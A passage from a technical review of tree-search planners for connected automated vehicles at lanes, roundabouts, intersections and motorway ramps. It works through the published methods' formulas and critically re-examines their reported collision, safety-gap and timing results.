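The second addition, the *action preference*, guides which actions the search tries first by setting the prior p(a) in the exploration bonus. Each action's prior is the sum of its speed and lane-keeping rewards, the parts of the reward that depend directly on the action, divided by the total of these rewards for all legal actions. The prior excludes collisions and arrivals because the planner must simulate the action to determine them.

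Suppose each vehicle earns a credit of 10 for accelerating and 1 for staying in lane. If both CAVs accelerate in their lanes, the action scores 22. If both stay in lane and hold a speed below the threshold, the action scores 2. The first action therefore receives an exploration bonus 11 times as large when the two actions have been visited equally often. If both CAVs brake and change lanes, the score and the bonus are zero, and the search returns to this action only if its average is the highest.

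This makes sense on a road where most vehicles should speed up, but it puts helpful braking at a disadvantage. If one CAV brakes in its lane to make room while the other holds its speed, the joint action also scores 2. The search then has to find the value of this manoeuvre with a much smaller bonus than accelerating gets.

The preference also changes how much the search explores overall. With the preference, the priors add up to 1, so their average over 81 legal actions is about 0.012. Without it, every prior is 1. If both versions use the same constant c, the average bonus is 81 times smaller with the preference, and a comparison between them measures the effect of reduced exploration as well as the effect of favoring certain actions.

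### Collisions and speed in 200 runs

Han and colleagues compared the full method with a plain tree search, versions that had only one of the two additions, a MARL baseline and a rule-based method, using the same 200 random starting situations for each. The full method reduced collisions by 89.21% compared with the MARL baseline and improved traffic efficiency by 12.40% compared with the rule-based method. The CAVs completed more than 90% of their tasks.

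The full method's reported collision rate is 0.15 per run at the default settings, or 30 collisions over 200 runs. The 89.21% reduction therefore implies about 278 collisions for the MARL baseline, while the rule-based method had only 4.

| Method | Collision count over 200 runs |
| --- | --- |
| MARL baseline | about 278 (implied) |
| Full method | 30 |
| Parallel update without action preference | 6 |
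| Rule-based method | 4 |

The rate of 0.15 counts the vehicles involved, so 30 may mean 15 two-vehicle crashes. If the 4 for the rule-based method also counts vehicles, the full method was 7.5 times as likely to crash. If the 4 counts crashes, the ratio is just under four. Either way, the rule-based method was clearly safer. The large reduction mostly reflects how badly the MARL baseline drove, since its 278 would mean about 139 crashes in 200 runs.

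The table also suggests that the action preference made the search less safe. With the parallel update alone, the search was about as safe as the rule-based method, since a difference between 4 and 6 is too small to mean much. Adding the action preference multiplied the count by five. In the 2024 version of the paper, adding the preference to the plain search likewise made the driving more aggressive, though it raised the average traffic score by 8.49%, mainly through higher speeds. The parallel update then removed only some of the added risk.

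The traffic score is the average reward per step, which the search maximizes. The paper's conclusion suggests that the 12.40% refers to this score. If so, the rule-based method was at a disadvantage, because it was not maximizing the reward. But it was also slower than the other methods, so the gain in efficiency is probably real.

The rate of 0.15 also depends on the collision penalty. Suppose a risky action scores 30 if it goes well, and a safer one always scores 25. If a collision scores −70, the search selects the riskier action as long as its collision risk is below 5%. If a collision scores −470, that limit drops to 1%.

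However, a larger penalty helps only if the search encounters the collision. If an action has a 1% risk of collision and gets 50 rollouts, about 61% of searches will contain no collision, and the size of the penalty will make no difference in those searches. A very large penalty also interferes with the parallel update. With a penalty of −2,000, one good rollout with a score of 20 would raise an untried sibling's average only to zero, not to 19.

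Han and colleagues describe a related problem in the 2024 version, where a dangerous action far in the future can lower the value of a good action now and make the driving too cautious. The parallel update makes this worse because the siblings it marks down also enter the averages higher up the tree. With 23 siblings at a weight of 0.01 each, one collision counts about 1.23 times in those averages.

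Most of the driving in these runs was fairly easy. The vehicles all start in the first half of the road, so most conflicts occur in the first few steps, and the CAVs usually pull away from the human-driven cars later. Averages over whole runs are therefore a poor measure of how well the methods handle traffic that stays dense.

### Search depth and computing time

With the parallel update, the search spends fewer rollouts on collisions and can follow promising actions further. The update more than doubled the average tree depth at the first two decisions. The action preference alone did not reliably deepen the tree and sometimes made it shallower, but using both gave the deepest trees. Each level covers 0.1 seconds, so a tree 20 levels deep covers only two seconds.

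Han and colleagues also varied the number of rollouts and the constant c. The traffic score improved up to about 200 rollouts and hardly at all after that. The search settled on a mediocre action too early if c was too small, and spread its rollouts too thinly to search far ahead if c was too large.

Han and colleagues acknowledge that a deeper search takes more computation, but they report no computing times, so it is unclear whether the coordinator could make a decision every 0.1 seconds. To do so, it would have to complete each rollout in half a millisecond, including the movements of all six vehicles at every step.

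All the published tests use two CAVs. More CAVs would make the search harder, and the parallel update would only partly help. After one collision, the update can mark down up to a third of all joint actions, however many CAVs there are, because the group it marks down depends on one vehicle's sideways move. With four CAVs, that is up to 2,187 of 6,561 actions. But the update does not help the search choose among safe actions. If each vehicle has only three safe options, four vehicles have 81 safe combinations, which is manageable with 200 rollouts, while eight vehicles have 6,561.

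### The boxed-in vehicle

The scene with the boxed-in vehicle comes from these tests. It starts with the six vehicles in these positions:

| Vehicle | Lane | Position along the road |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CAV 6 (boxed in) | right | 15.5 m |
| HDV 3 | right | 24.3 m |
| HDV 2 | middle | 13.4 m |
| CAV 5 (helper) | middle | 23.5 m |
| HDV 1 | left | 14.1 m |
| HDV 4 | left | 34.2 m |

With the full method, CAV 5 brakes at the first step, HDV 2 slows down behind it, and CAV 6 moves into the gap and accelerates towards its destination. With the plain search or only one of the two additions, CAV 5 prioritizes its own progress and CAV 6 remains stuck behind HDV 3.

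HDV 2 cannot avoid the braking car by changing lanes, because HDV 1 is beside it on the left and CAV 6 is beside it on the right. This makes its reaction unusually easy to predict. CAV 6 can't count on HDV 2 to let it in voluntarily. In Erdmann's description of the lane-change model, a vehicle that wants to move left but has to let the car behind pass first can make that car slow down only if its own speed is above 27 m/s, and the vehicles in this test never exceed 20 m/s.

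The driver model may also partly explain why HDV 2 slows down. If all the cars are 5 metres long, the gap between CAV 5 and HDV 2 is about 5 metres at the start. With the braking rate and headway from the earlier example, HDV 2's safe speed is then 8.5 m/s, so its driver would slow down even if CAV 5 held its speed. If CAV 5 had slowed to 8 m/s at the same gap, HDV 2's safe speed would be 7 m/s, and its driver would slow down more.

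Finding this plan requires looking at least 17 steps past the first braking decision, because a car that brakes at 3.5 m/s² beside one that holds its speed needs about 1.7 seconds to fall back by 5 metres, and the benefit doesn't appear until then. A reward that far ahead keeps 84% of its weight with the discount factor of 0.99, but would keep only 17% with 0.9. This fits the 2024 version's observation that cooperative behaviour sometimes disappears when the discount factor or the number of rollouts is lower.

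The case shows that a search over joint actions can find this kind of help without a rule for it. But Han and colleagues picked the scene from their 200 random situations because it was particularly challenging, and they do not report how many of the others led to similar cooperation. The failure of the three simpler versions also comes from one starting situation, and another run might have turned out differently because driver behaviour was random and the search used few rollouts.

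### Who pays for the gap

Han and colleagues call CAV 5's braking a sacrifice and write that such strategies need an explicit ethical framework, which they do not provide. If CAV 5 brakes for 1.5 seconds and then accelerates to 20 m/s, instead of accelerating from the start, it loses about 38 metres, which delays its passengers by about 1.9 seconds. Most people would accept that delay if others did the same for them on another day.

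The reward does not account for time a car has already lost by helping others. It gives all vehicles equal weight, much like λ = 1, and at each decision the coordinator favours the plan with the highest expected total. A car that is often in a convenient position to help could repeatedly lose time while another always benefits. Its passengers cannot refuse because the coordinator's instructions are binding. Operators could limit this by recording each car's losses or by giving other vehicles less weight.

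The driver of HDV 2 also loses speed and is put in danger, despite never having agreed to cooperate. In the 2024 version, the reward includes this driver's lost speed, but the search cannot properly account for the danger, because its simulated drivers react as the Krauss model prescribes. Suppose again that the gap is about 5 metres and CAV 5 brakes from 10 to 4.75 m/s. A human driver who reacts after one second and then brakes equally hard closes the gap by 5.25 metres, which is just enough to hit CAV 5. If CAV 5 brakes for only one second, the gap shrinks by 3.5 metres, which leaves about 1.5 metres between the vehicles.

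Han and colleagues acknowledge that their identical, rule-following drivers do not cover the full range of human behaviour and that the method gives no formal safety guarantee. They propose extending it with learned measures of similarity, neural networks that suggest good actions, and a decentralized version that can cope with delayed or lost messages. None of these would by itself stop a CAV from braking sharply in front of a driver who is following too closely. A simple braking limit based on the actual gap and a cautious estimate of the driver's reaction time would prevent this. With a gap of 5 metres and an assumed reaction time of 1.5 seconds, CAV 5 could slow by at most 3.3 m/s before it had to wait for HDV 2 to drop back.

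## Pruning unsafe branches at roundabouts and intersections (Lin and colleagues, 2025 to 2026)

In Han and colleagues' search, a dangerous action loses score only after a rollout has ended in a collision. A search from a group at the University of Glasgow checks for danger earlier, by calculating the risk between vehicles whenever it adds a node. If the risk is too high, it cuts the branch and runs no rollouts from it. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent MCTS for Safety-Critical Coordination in Mixed-Autonomy Roundabouts* applies this to a two-lane roundabout without traffic lights. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025) described a first version in *Safety-Critical Multi-Agent MCTS for Mixed Traffic Coordination at Unsignalized Roundabout*, and a companion paper covers an intersection.

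The search needs a way to discard actions because each vehicle has so many. In the first version, an action combines one of five accelerations, one of five steering rates and one of three lane choices, which makes 75 possible actions per vehicle. Four CAVs therefore have about 31.6 million joint actions, compared with 6,561 in Han and colleagues' scheme.

### Checking the risk at each node

A node has to pass three checks. Every CAV must keep a minimum distance from the road edge, the risk between any two CAVs must not exceed 0.8, and the risk between a CAV and an HDV must not exceed 0.6. The stricter limit for HDVs gives human drivers more room.

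Both kinds of risk depend on a safe distance that adapts to the situation:

d_safe = max( d_min, κ·|Δv| ) · α_v · α_φ · α_l · α_z

Here d_min is a base distance (2 metres by default), Δv is the difference between the two vehicles' speeds, and κ converts that difference into a distance. The four factors α enlarge the result to account for differences in speed, heading and lane, and for the zone of the roundabout.

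Suppose two cars are circulating in different lanes, and their speeds differ by 1 m/s and their headings by 18 degrees. With plausible invented settings, the factors might be 1.04 for speed, 1.02 for heading, 1.2 for lane and 2 for the zone. The safe distance is then about 5.1 metres.

The zone factor has the largest effect in this example, and its definition is odd. Read literally, it doubles the distance when both vehicles are in the circulating lanes or both are on the approaches and exits. It stays at 1 when one vehicle is circulating and the other is about to enter, even though this is the typical conflict at a roundabout.

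The main risk term compares the actual distance d with the safe distance:

r = exp( 1 − d / d_safe ) · ( 1 + |Δv| / v_max )

For two cars at the same speed, r is 1 when they are exactly the safe distance apart and rises to 2.7 when they touch. A further term looks ahead over T steps:

R = (1/T) · Σₜ ρₜ / (1 + t)

The penalty ρₜ is (1 − d/d_safe)² if the vehicles are too close at step t, and zero otherwise. (The formula in the later version would also penalize vehicles that are far apart, which looks like a typing error.) The total risk between two CAVs is a weighted sum of r and R.

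The limits of 0.8 and 0.6 mean little without these formulas and weights. Suppose the safe distance is 5 metres, the speeds are equal, and only r counts, with a weight of 1. A limit of 0.8 then keeps two CAVs at least 6.1 metres apart, and a limit of 0.6 keeps a CAV at least 7.6 metres from an HDV. The first version used exp( −d / d_safe ) instead, which would allow distances as short as 1.1 and 2.6 metres under the same limits.

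The look-ahead term probably prunes very little by itself. Over eight steps, R cannot exceed 0.23 even if the vehicles overlap throughout, so its weight would have to be about 3.5 for the term to reach the limit of 0.8. The search can still avoid a future conflict because it repeats the checks at every deeper node.

Pruning a branch is more drastic than penalizing it, which is what Han and colleagues do, because no later rollout can correct the decision. The published search rule also does not specify what to do when every action at a node is too risky. A car with one human driver close behind and another alongside might be in that position, and would still have to act. A practical planner needs a fallback, such as choosing the least risky action or braking gently.

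### Human drivers as a range of positions

For an HDV, the planner starts with the position that the Intelligent Driver Model predicts and surrounds it with a normal distribution, which widens over time. The variance of the driver's distance from the centre of the roundabout grows as

σ²·t + ε²·t²

The planner multiplies this by a lane factor, which in the first version is 0.3 for the inner lane and 1.2 for the outer lane, on the grounds that outer-lane drivers are freer to change their movements. The other factors, for the driver's angle around the roundabout, speed, heading and lane, are all larger for the outer lane too. Uncertainty also rises near an exit, where a driver may leave or continue.

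For example, let σ² be 0.04 and ε² be 0.01, with distances in metres and time in seconds. After four seconds, the basic variance is 0.32 square metres, and the standard deviation is 0.31 metres for a driver in the inner lane and 0.62 metres for one in the outer lane. Lin and colleagues give a ratio of about 2.3 between the lanes after 12 seconds.

This distribution adds a third term to the risk between a CAV and an HDV. The paper calls it the collision probability, but it is the probability that the two vehicles will be closer than the safe distance. If the predicted gap is 7 metres and the safe distance is 5, this probability is about 2% with a standard deviation of 1 metre and 16% with a standard deviation of 2 metres. A manoeuvre that passes the check beside an inner-lane driver can therefore fail it beside an outer-lane driver.

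The rollouts also draw the HDVs' actions from this distribution, so the search includes some drivers who brake late or drift outwards. But the distribution is still centred on an IDM driver. Entering without yielding is a different kind of behaviour from following the car ahead with some noise, and a wider distribution may give it very little weight.

### Rewards and Shapley values

Each vehicle's reward combines its own results with those of the others, using a cooperation factor λ much like the one in the 2016 planner:

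Rᵢ = ( Q_self + λ·Q_other ) / ( 1 + λ·(N − 1) )

Q_self covers safety, efficiency, comfort and lane choice. Q_other sums the same terms, except comfort, for the other vehicles. The first version of the planner adjusted λ for each human driver by comparing predicted with actual behaviour. The later version uses fixed values, such as 0.4 for an HDV, so it no longer adapts to a particular driver who is unwilling to yield.

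The planner then weights each CAV's reward by its Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much a member contributes to a group. The Shapley value is the average rise in the group's value when that member joins, taken over all possible orders in which the members could join one at a time.

Suppose CAV A is circulating and CAV B wants to enter. Alone, A would achieve a value of 4 and B a value of 1, but together they achieve 9. If A joins the coalition first, A contributes 4 and B contributes 5. If B joins first, B contributes 1 and A contributes 8. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of 6 for A and 3 for B, which add up to 9.

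This calculation is informative because the two cars achieve more together than separately. However, the paper defines a group's value as the sum of its members' rewards in the current state, with all vehicles acting as planned. Each member then adds exactly its own reward in every order, so its Shapley value is simply Rᵢ. The overall objective multiplies the two:

Σ φᵢ·Rᵢ = Σ Rᵢ²

Maximising this sum of squares would not make sense. Two CAVs with rewards of 4 each would score 32, but rewards of 7 and 1 would score 50, so the search would favour the unequal plan. The problem is worse with negative rewards, and most of the terms here are penalties. Two CAVs with −3 each would score 18, but only 2 with −1 each, so the search would favour the larger penalties. The simulations presumably used a different calculation, perhaps one in which a group's value depends on who cooperates, but the published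 formulas do not include it.

### Results at the roundabout

In the fully automated test, four CAVs approach the roundabout from different directions. The mixed test adds four HDVs, for a CAV penetration rate of 50%. Lin and colleagues compare their search with two methods from game theory. In the Stackelberg method, one vehicle commits to an action and the others respond. The Nash method looks for a combination of actions in which no vehicle would gain by changing only its own action.

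Besides collisions, they measure post-encroachment time (PET), the time between one vehicle leaving a conflict area and another entering it. A PET below 1 second counts as a violation. The search looks eight levels deep in these results:

| Method | Collisions, 100% CAVs | Collisions, 50% CAVs | PET violations, 100% CAVs | PET violations, 50% CAVs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stackelberg | 16% | 33% | 26.1% | 28.0% |
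| Nash | 11% | 29% | 13.2% | 15.2% |
| Tree search | 0% | 2% | 0% | 3.1% |

The abstract's PET figures for the tree search, 1.0% with all CAVs and 3.2% in mixed traffic, differ from those in the text. The difference in mixed traffic is trivial, but the one with all CAVs matters because the text reports no violations.

Lin and colleagues do not state the number of runs. The collision rates are all whole percentages, including odd numbers such as 11% and 29%, which would fit 100 runs per setting. If so, the difference between 0% and 2% is two runs and could easily be chance. A true collision rate of 2% or 3% could still produce no collisions in 100 runs.

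The large gap to the other methods is more reliable, but those methods were weak baselines. The cars mostly travel at 3 to 5 m/s, and a car braking at 3 m/s² from 5 m/s stops in about 4 metres, so a method that crashes in a third of its runs is easy to beat.

The first version has a more useful comparison, with the same kind of search but no adaptive risk evaluation. That search had a collision rate of 13.7% with all CAVs and 16.5% in mixed traffic. With the risk evaluation and a depth of eight, the rates fell to 0.2% and 1.5%. Depth also helped, since a search only three levels deep had rates of 3.5% and 4.8%.

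The first version also reports how many vehicles reached their destinations. In mixed traffic, 92.9% arrived and 1.5% collided, which leaves 5.6% unaccounted for if both rates refer to vehicles. When all vehicles are CAVs, the remainder is 5.4%. Some of these vehicles may have waited too long for a safe gap, which is a natural weakness of a planner that rules out risky actions.

Safety did not improve steadily with the share of CAVs:

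| Penetration rate | PET violations |
| --- | --- |
| 20% to 33.3% | 1.0% to 3.7% |
| 42.8% | 3.7% |
| Up to 57.1% | about 3.2% |
| 66.7% to 100% | down to 0.9% |

Lin and colleagues describe this as a general improvement, but the best result at low penetration is almost as good as the best at high penetration. The number of vehicles must also have changed between tests. With eight vehicles, penetration rates can only be multiples of 12.5%, while 42.8% requires three CAVs among seven vehicles, or the same ratio with more vehicles. The table therefore mixes the effect of more CAVs with the effect of more or less traffic.

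### Changing one part at a time

Another set of tests, run in mixed traffic, changes one part of the planner at a time. The default planner uses a basic distance of 2 metres, Shapley values and lane-specific uncertainty.

| Change to the planner | Collisions | PET violations | Average deviation from path | Average minimum distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (default) | 2% | 3.1% | 0.73 m | 2.7 m |
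| Basic distance of 1 m | 9% | 8.2% | 0.56 m | 1.3 m |
| Basic distance of 3 m | 1% | 2.4% | 1.42 m | 3.6 m |
| Equal sharing of rewards | 14% | 10.2% | 1.63 m | 1.1 m |
| Sharing by distance | 7% | 5.3% | 1.12 m | 2.4 m |
| IDM without uncertainty | 0% | 1.9% | 0.52 m | 2.5 m |
| Same uncertainty in both lanes | 11% | 8.7% | 1.66 m | 1.3 m |

Increasing the basic distance reduces collisions, but the cars stray farther from their intended paths to maintain the larger margin.

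The driver-model results are more surprising, because the planner had no collisions when it treated the IDM prediction as certain and did worse when it allowed for either kind of uncertainty. Lin and colleagues explain that the simulated drivers followed the same model, so the prediction was right. They argue that a planner that treats the prediction as certain would have no margin for real drivers who behave differently. That is reasonable, but the test contains no such drivers, so it measures only the drawback of allowing for uncertainty and not the benefit.

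The same problem affects the comparison between the two kinds of uncertainty. If the simulated drivers are equally predictable in both lanes, a more accurate description of them cannot explain why the lane-specific model performed better. The reason may be that the model includes so little uncertainty for the inner lane, where its factors range from 0.2 to 0.6. The collision rates fit this explanation, since they were 0% with no uncertainty, 2% with reduced uncertainty in one lane and 11% with the same uncertainty everywhere.

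Lin and colleagues attribute the 11% to excessive caution, which they say causes hesitation and deadlock. That could happen if the risk check cuts every good action. But caution alone doesn't explain the result, since raising the basic distance to 3 metres also made the planner more cautious and slightly reduced collisions. With uniform uncertainty, the cars also came much closer together, to 1.3 metres on average. It would help to know how often the search ran out of permitted actions.

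A better experiment would give the simulated drivers habits that the planner does not know about, such as late braking or sudden exits, and vary their strength. At some point, the benefits of accounting for uncertainty should then outweigh the drawbacks. Without that test, the 2% is evidence that the planner can tolerate its own safety margin, but it tells us little about how the planner would cope with errors in the driver model.

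The reward results are also hard to interpret. Lin and colleagues suggest that vehicles have no incentive to cooperate when they share rewards equally. Dividing credit fairly can help agents that learn from a shared reward, because each needs to find out which of its own actions helped, but this planner doesn't learn. Equal sharing should make it maximize the vehicles' total reward, as most cooperative planners do, so its 14% collision rate with equal sharing needs another explanation.

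### How many vehicles the search can handle

Lin and colleagues report a planning time of 58 milliseconds for four CAVs and estimate that the method could handle six to eight in real time. Their own formula for the worst case grows much faster:

K · |A|^N · D · N · M · d²

K is the number of iterations, |A| the number of actions per vehicle, N the number of CAVs, D the search depth, M the number of HDVs, and d the number of values that describe a vehicle's state. With 15 actions per vehicle, going from four to eight CAVs multiplies |A|^N by 50,625. If the computing time rose in proportion, 58 milliseconds would become about 49 minutes.

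The estimate of six to eight CAVs looks more consistent with linear growth, in which case six would take 87 milliseconds and eight would take 116. The limit of 100 milliseconds falls between the two.

The main difficulty, which neither calculation captures, is that a search with a fixed number of iterations leaves more joint actions untried as vehicles are added, though it need not become much slower. If pruning leaves each vehicle with an average of 4.5 of its 15 actions, four CAVs have about 410 joint actions, which 300 iterations can sample fairly well. Eight CAVs have about 168,000, and 300 iterations would miss at least 99.8% of them.

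In the doctoral thesis *Safety-Critical Decision Making and Coordination for Autonomous Vehicles in Mixed Traffic*, Lin (2026) found that a plain tree search had no collisions when there were four automated vehicles at an intersection. With eight vehicles, some turning left and others going straight, it had collisions in 22.5% of runs, which made it far too unsafe to use. Its speed in the eight-vehicle case was nearly real-time, at 117 milliseconds per decision.

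Lin's solution is to stop searching over joint actions. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Scalable and Safe Multi-Agent Coordination with Reconstructed Level-k Monte Carlo Tree Search*, which adapts level-k reasoning, a theory of how people with limited foresight predict one another. The method works in three stages:

1. At level 0, every vehicle gets a cautious trajectory, calculated as if all the others kept their present speed and direction.
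2. A level-1 vehicle searches for its own best actions while the others follow their level-0 trajectories.
3. A level-2 vehicle does the same, but predicts that level-1 vehicles will carry out the plans from the previous stage.

Each search covers one vehicle's actions and treats the others' behaviour as given. Eight vehicles with 15 actions each therefore have 120 options in total per step, instead of 2.6 billion combinations. A vehicle also ignores others whose paths don't conflict with its own. In two tests of 40 runs each, with eight automated vehicles, this method had no collisions and took 55 and 61 milliseconds per decision.

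These figures average 58 milliseconds, the same time that the roundabout paper reports. The roundabout paper's table of operation counts also has the same numbers as the thesis's table for the level-k method, from about 10⁸⁵ for a joint search down to about 63,000. The timing may therefore come from the level-k planner, whose computation does grow roughly linearly. If so, neither the timing nor the estimate of six to eight CAVs is evidence about the joint search that the roundabout paper describes.

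The first version contains the only timings that clearly come from the roundabout. Runs took 26.5 seconds on average with four CAVs, and 30.1 seconds with four CAVs and four HDVs. The table labels these figures as simulation time, but the text labels them as computation time. If they are computation times, the planner kept up with real time only if each run covered at least that many seconds of driving.

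### A joint plan without communication

In the roundabout paper, Lin and colleagues aim to find the best joint action for all the CAVs. They also include the HDVs in the joint action space, although the driver model determines the HDVs' actions. But they note in the conclusion that each CAV plans independently, without communication between vehicles.

One way to reconcile the two is for each CAV to search over everyone's actions and carry out its own part, as in the 2016 merging planner. This works if all the CAVs arrive at the same plan. Suppose two CAVs can resolve a conflict equally well with either going first, and each picks one of the two plans at random. They will agree half the time, both go a quarter of the time, and both wait a quarter of the time. The next round of planning may resolve the mismatch, but there is little time for that at a roundabout entrance.

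Independent planning also weakens the case for the looser risk limit between CAVs. The planner allows them a risk of 0.8 because it can calculate their future movements exactly from their chosen accelerations and steering. Without communication, a CAV has no access to another CAV's chosen actions or planned exit. It has to predict the other CAV's movements much as it would a human driver's, so it would be safer to apply the limit of 0.6 to CAVs too.

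If the simulated CAVs planned separately, their 0% collision rate is more impressive than it would be for a single shared search. Running identical software on identical, error-free observations may have helped them agree. Cars from two manufacturers, with different sensors and different values of λ, would agree less often.

### The companion paper on intersections

The companion paper applies the same ideas to an intersection without traffic lights. According to its abstract, published by the University of Glasgow, it combines adaptive safe distances with IDM predictions and an uncertainty range around them. When all vehicles were automated, the method had no PET violations and reduced deviations from the intended paths by up to 37.56% compared with other methods. In mixed traffic with 50% CAVs, 2.8% of cases were PET violations, and the method reduced deviations by up to 62.43%.

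Lin's thesis contains a mixed-traffic test with matching results (a PET violation rate of 2.8% and a 62.4% smaller deviation than the Stackelberg method). But the thesis attributes them to the level-k planner, so it is unclear which search produced them. The thesis counts any PET below 2 seconds as a violation, so its 2.8% is based on a stricter limit than the roundabout's 3.1%, which used 1 second.

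In this test, four automated vehicles and four HDVs meet at a symmetric intersection. There were 40 runs per method, so each percentage corresponds to a small number of collisions:

| Method | Runs with a collision, out of 40 | PET below 2 s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stackelberg | 14 | 44.9% |
| Nash | 12 | 21.7% |
| Plain tree search | 7 | not given |
| Lin's planner, 4 steps deep | 2 | 10.1% |
| Lin's planner, 9 steps deep | 1 | 2.8% |

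Vehicles clearly kept larger gaps with the deeper search, but one collision against two is no evidence that they crashed less often. The thesis also reports this result inconsistently. The collision rate is 2.5% in its table, below 2% in its abstract, and zero in the introduction to the chapter.

The simulated drivers are more varied than at the roundabout. Each has a driving style between 0 (cautious) and 1 (aggressive). Compared with the most cautious drivers, the most aggressive accelerate up to 50% harder, follow with a 40% shorter time gap and stop 30% closer to the car ahead. The planner estimates each driver's style by comparing the observed acceleration with the IDM's predictions for five styles.

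It then adds a margin to the safe distance that depends on how uncertain the prediction is:

d = d_safe + 2·√( total variance )

With a total variance of 0.25, the margin is 1 metre. The total adds the variances of position, speed and heading, which have different units, so its size is partly arbitrary. The roundabout planner draws random HDV movements during rollouts, but this one uses the average prediction in every rollout, because Lin found that random draws would make the results too noisy. The wider margin therefore has to account for the uncertainty in the prediction.

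With a fixed safe distance of 2 metres, 8.7% of cases here were PET violations. Adjusting the distance for relative speed alone reduced this to 4.6%, and the full adaptive-distance formula reduced it to 2.8%. Violations again peaked at a penetration rate of 42.8%, with 5.6% of cases, and there were none at rates of 66.7% or higher. Lin suggests that the middle range is hardest because the automated vehicles have to both coordinate with one another and adapt to human drivers.

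The violation rate rose only modestly, from 2.3% when most drivers were cautious to 3.8% when most were aggressive. This is a better test than the one at the roundabout because the planner had to infer each driver's style. But even the most aggressive drivers followed the IDM, the same formula the planner uses to assess them.

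## Ramp merging and traffic signals: tree search combined with trajectory optimization

Lin's planners build each vehicle's path from movements that the search selects. A search can instead make only the discrete decisions, such as which gap a car should enter, and leave the path to an optimization method. Xu and colleagues (2019) divided the work this way at roadworks, but every vehicle was a CAV. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) took the same approach to merging at a motorway ramp, in traffic that included human drivers, in *Cooperative control method for freeway ramp merging in mixed traffic environments*. They call their method MCTS-H, after the Hamiltonian, a function that the trajectory calculation uses.

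The road has one main lane, a ramp and a 200-metre acceleration lane. MCTS-H relies on radio, unlike the 2016 merging planner. A central coordinator sends instructions to the CAVs through roadside units, starting 400 metres before the merge point.

### Choosing a gap and a way to open it

The coordinator plans for one ramp vehicle at a time. Each gap between vehicles in the main lane becomes a node in the first layer of the tree. The second layer holds up to four actions for each gap:

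| Action | Vehicles that adjust |
| --- | --- |
| Natural merging | Ramp vehicle only |
| Follower decelerates | Ramp vehicle and the vehicle behind the gap |
| Leader accelerates | Ramp vehicle and the vehicle ahead of the gap |
| Dual cooperation | All three |

Each action sets conditions for the moment of merging, t_m. Under natural merging, the ramp vehicle's position, speed and acceleration must satisfy

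x_lag + d_safe ≤ x_r ≤ x_lead − d_safe,  v_r = v_des,  a_r = 0

The vehicles behind and ahead of the gap are at x_lag and x_lead, d_safe is the minimum safe distance, and v_des is the desired merging speed, 20 m/s in the tests. The cooperative actions add a condition that lengthens the gap. For instance, if the follower decelerates, it must end up ΔL farther behind the leader.

An HDV at one end of a gap rules out every action that would require it to move. If CAVs and HDVs mix at random, the gaps divide as follows:

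| Penetration rate | No CAV at either end | One CAV | Two CAVs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| 40% | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| 60% | 16% | 48% | 36% |
| 80% | 4% | 32% | 64% |

At 20%, nearly two thirds of the gaps allow only natural merging, and many of those are too short. The minimum headway is 1.5 seconds, so the ramp vehicle needs a gap of about 3 seconds. With 1,100 vehicles per hour arriving at random in the main lane, about 40% of gaps are at least that long.

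Wang and colleagues also assume in all four actions that the ramp vehicle is a CAV. They do not explain what the coordinator does for human drivers on the ramp, who would make up 80% of ramp traffic at a penetration rate of 20%.

The upper layer scores a decision by

J_decision = ω_e · | t_max − t_m | + ω_s · Σ ( v(t_m) − v_des )²

The first term, weighted 0.4, grows the earlier the vehicle merges before the latest possible time t_max. The second, weighted 0.3, adds up how far the vehicles in the group are from the desired speed at the merge. Wang and colleagues describe the second term as a penalty, yet the formula adds it to the first, which rewards early merging. The code presumably subtracts it. In that case, one vehicle that is 3 m/s off the desired speed counts as much as merging almost 7 seconds later. The sum covers only the two or three vehicles in the group, so it does not penalize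 a plan for forcing cars farther back to brake.

The tree has only 20 action nodes, four for each of five gaps. The planner scores each one by computing its trajectory, with no random driver behaviour, so a second visit to a node with the same merging time would return the same score. The planner could therefore check all 20. It also has to choose the merging time, which would enlarge the search, but the published algorithm doesn't specify how the search does this. The settings include a maximum search depth of 10, so the code may search more than the two layers in the paper.

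### From a decision to a trajectory

Before it computes a trajectory, the search makes a quick check. It works out the constant acceleration that would bring a vehicle to its required position in the available time T:

ā = 2 · [ x(t_m) − x(t₀) − v(t₀) · T ] / T²

If ā lies outside the range from −4 to 3.5 m/s², or the vehicle's final speed would exceed the 33 m/s limit, the search gives the branch a severe penalty and moves on. It also rejects branches with too little distance between vehicles. The formula uses the distance at the start of the plan, which is probably another misprint, because it would exclude the short gaps that cooperation is supposed to widen.

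For the remaining branches, the lower layer looks for the smoothest trajectory. Its control input u is jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, and it minimizes

J_control = ½ ∫ ( ω_a · a² + ω_u · u² ) dt

The squares make one hard braking manoeuvre more expensive than a long gentle one. To find the minimum, Wang and colleagues use Pontryagin's minimum principle. It combines the cost at each instant with the laws of motion in a single function, the Hamiltonian:

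H = ½ ( ω_a · a² + ω_u · u² ) + p₁·v + p₂·a + p₃·u

The multipliers p₁, p₂ and p₃ measure how much a small change in position, speed or acceleration would alter the remaining cost. At every instant, the best jerk is the one that minimizes H. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives

u = −p₃ / ω_u

The multipliers follow their own equations: p₁ stays constant, p₂ changes at the rate −p₁, and p₃ changes at the rate −ω_a·a − p₂. Solving all of these together gives the acceleration as

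a(t) = k₁·e^(κt) + k₂·e^(−κt) + k₃·t + k₄, with κ = √( ω_a / ω_u )

Integrating the acceleration once gives the speed and twice gives the position, and each integration adds one constant. Six known values determine the six constants: the position, speed and acceleration at the start and at the end. The planner therefore only has to solve six linear equations per vehicle, which replaces the rollout of an ordinary tree search.

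### One merge through both layers

Suppose a ramp CAV is 400 metres from the merge point and travelling at 20 m/s. Three gaps in the main lane will reach the merge point after 12, 16 and 20 seconds. The quick check gives these results:

| Gap arrives after | Constant acceleration | Final speed | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 s | 2.2 m/s² | 46.7 m/s | Rejected |
| 16 s | 0.6 m/s² | 30 m/s | Accepted |
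| 20 s | 0 | 20 m/s | Accepted |

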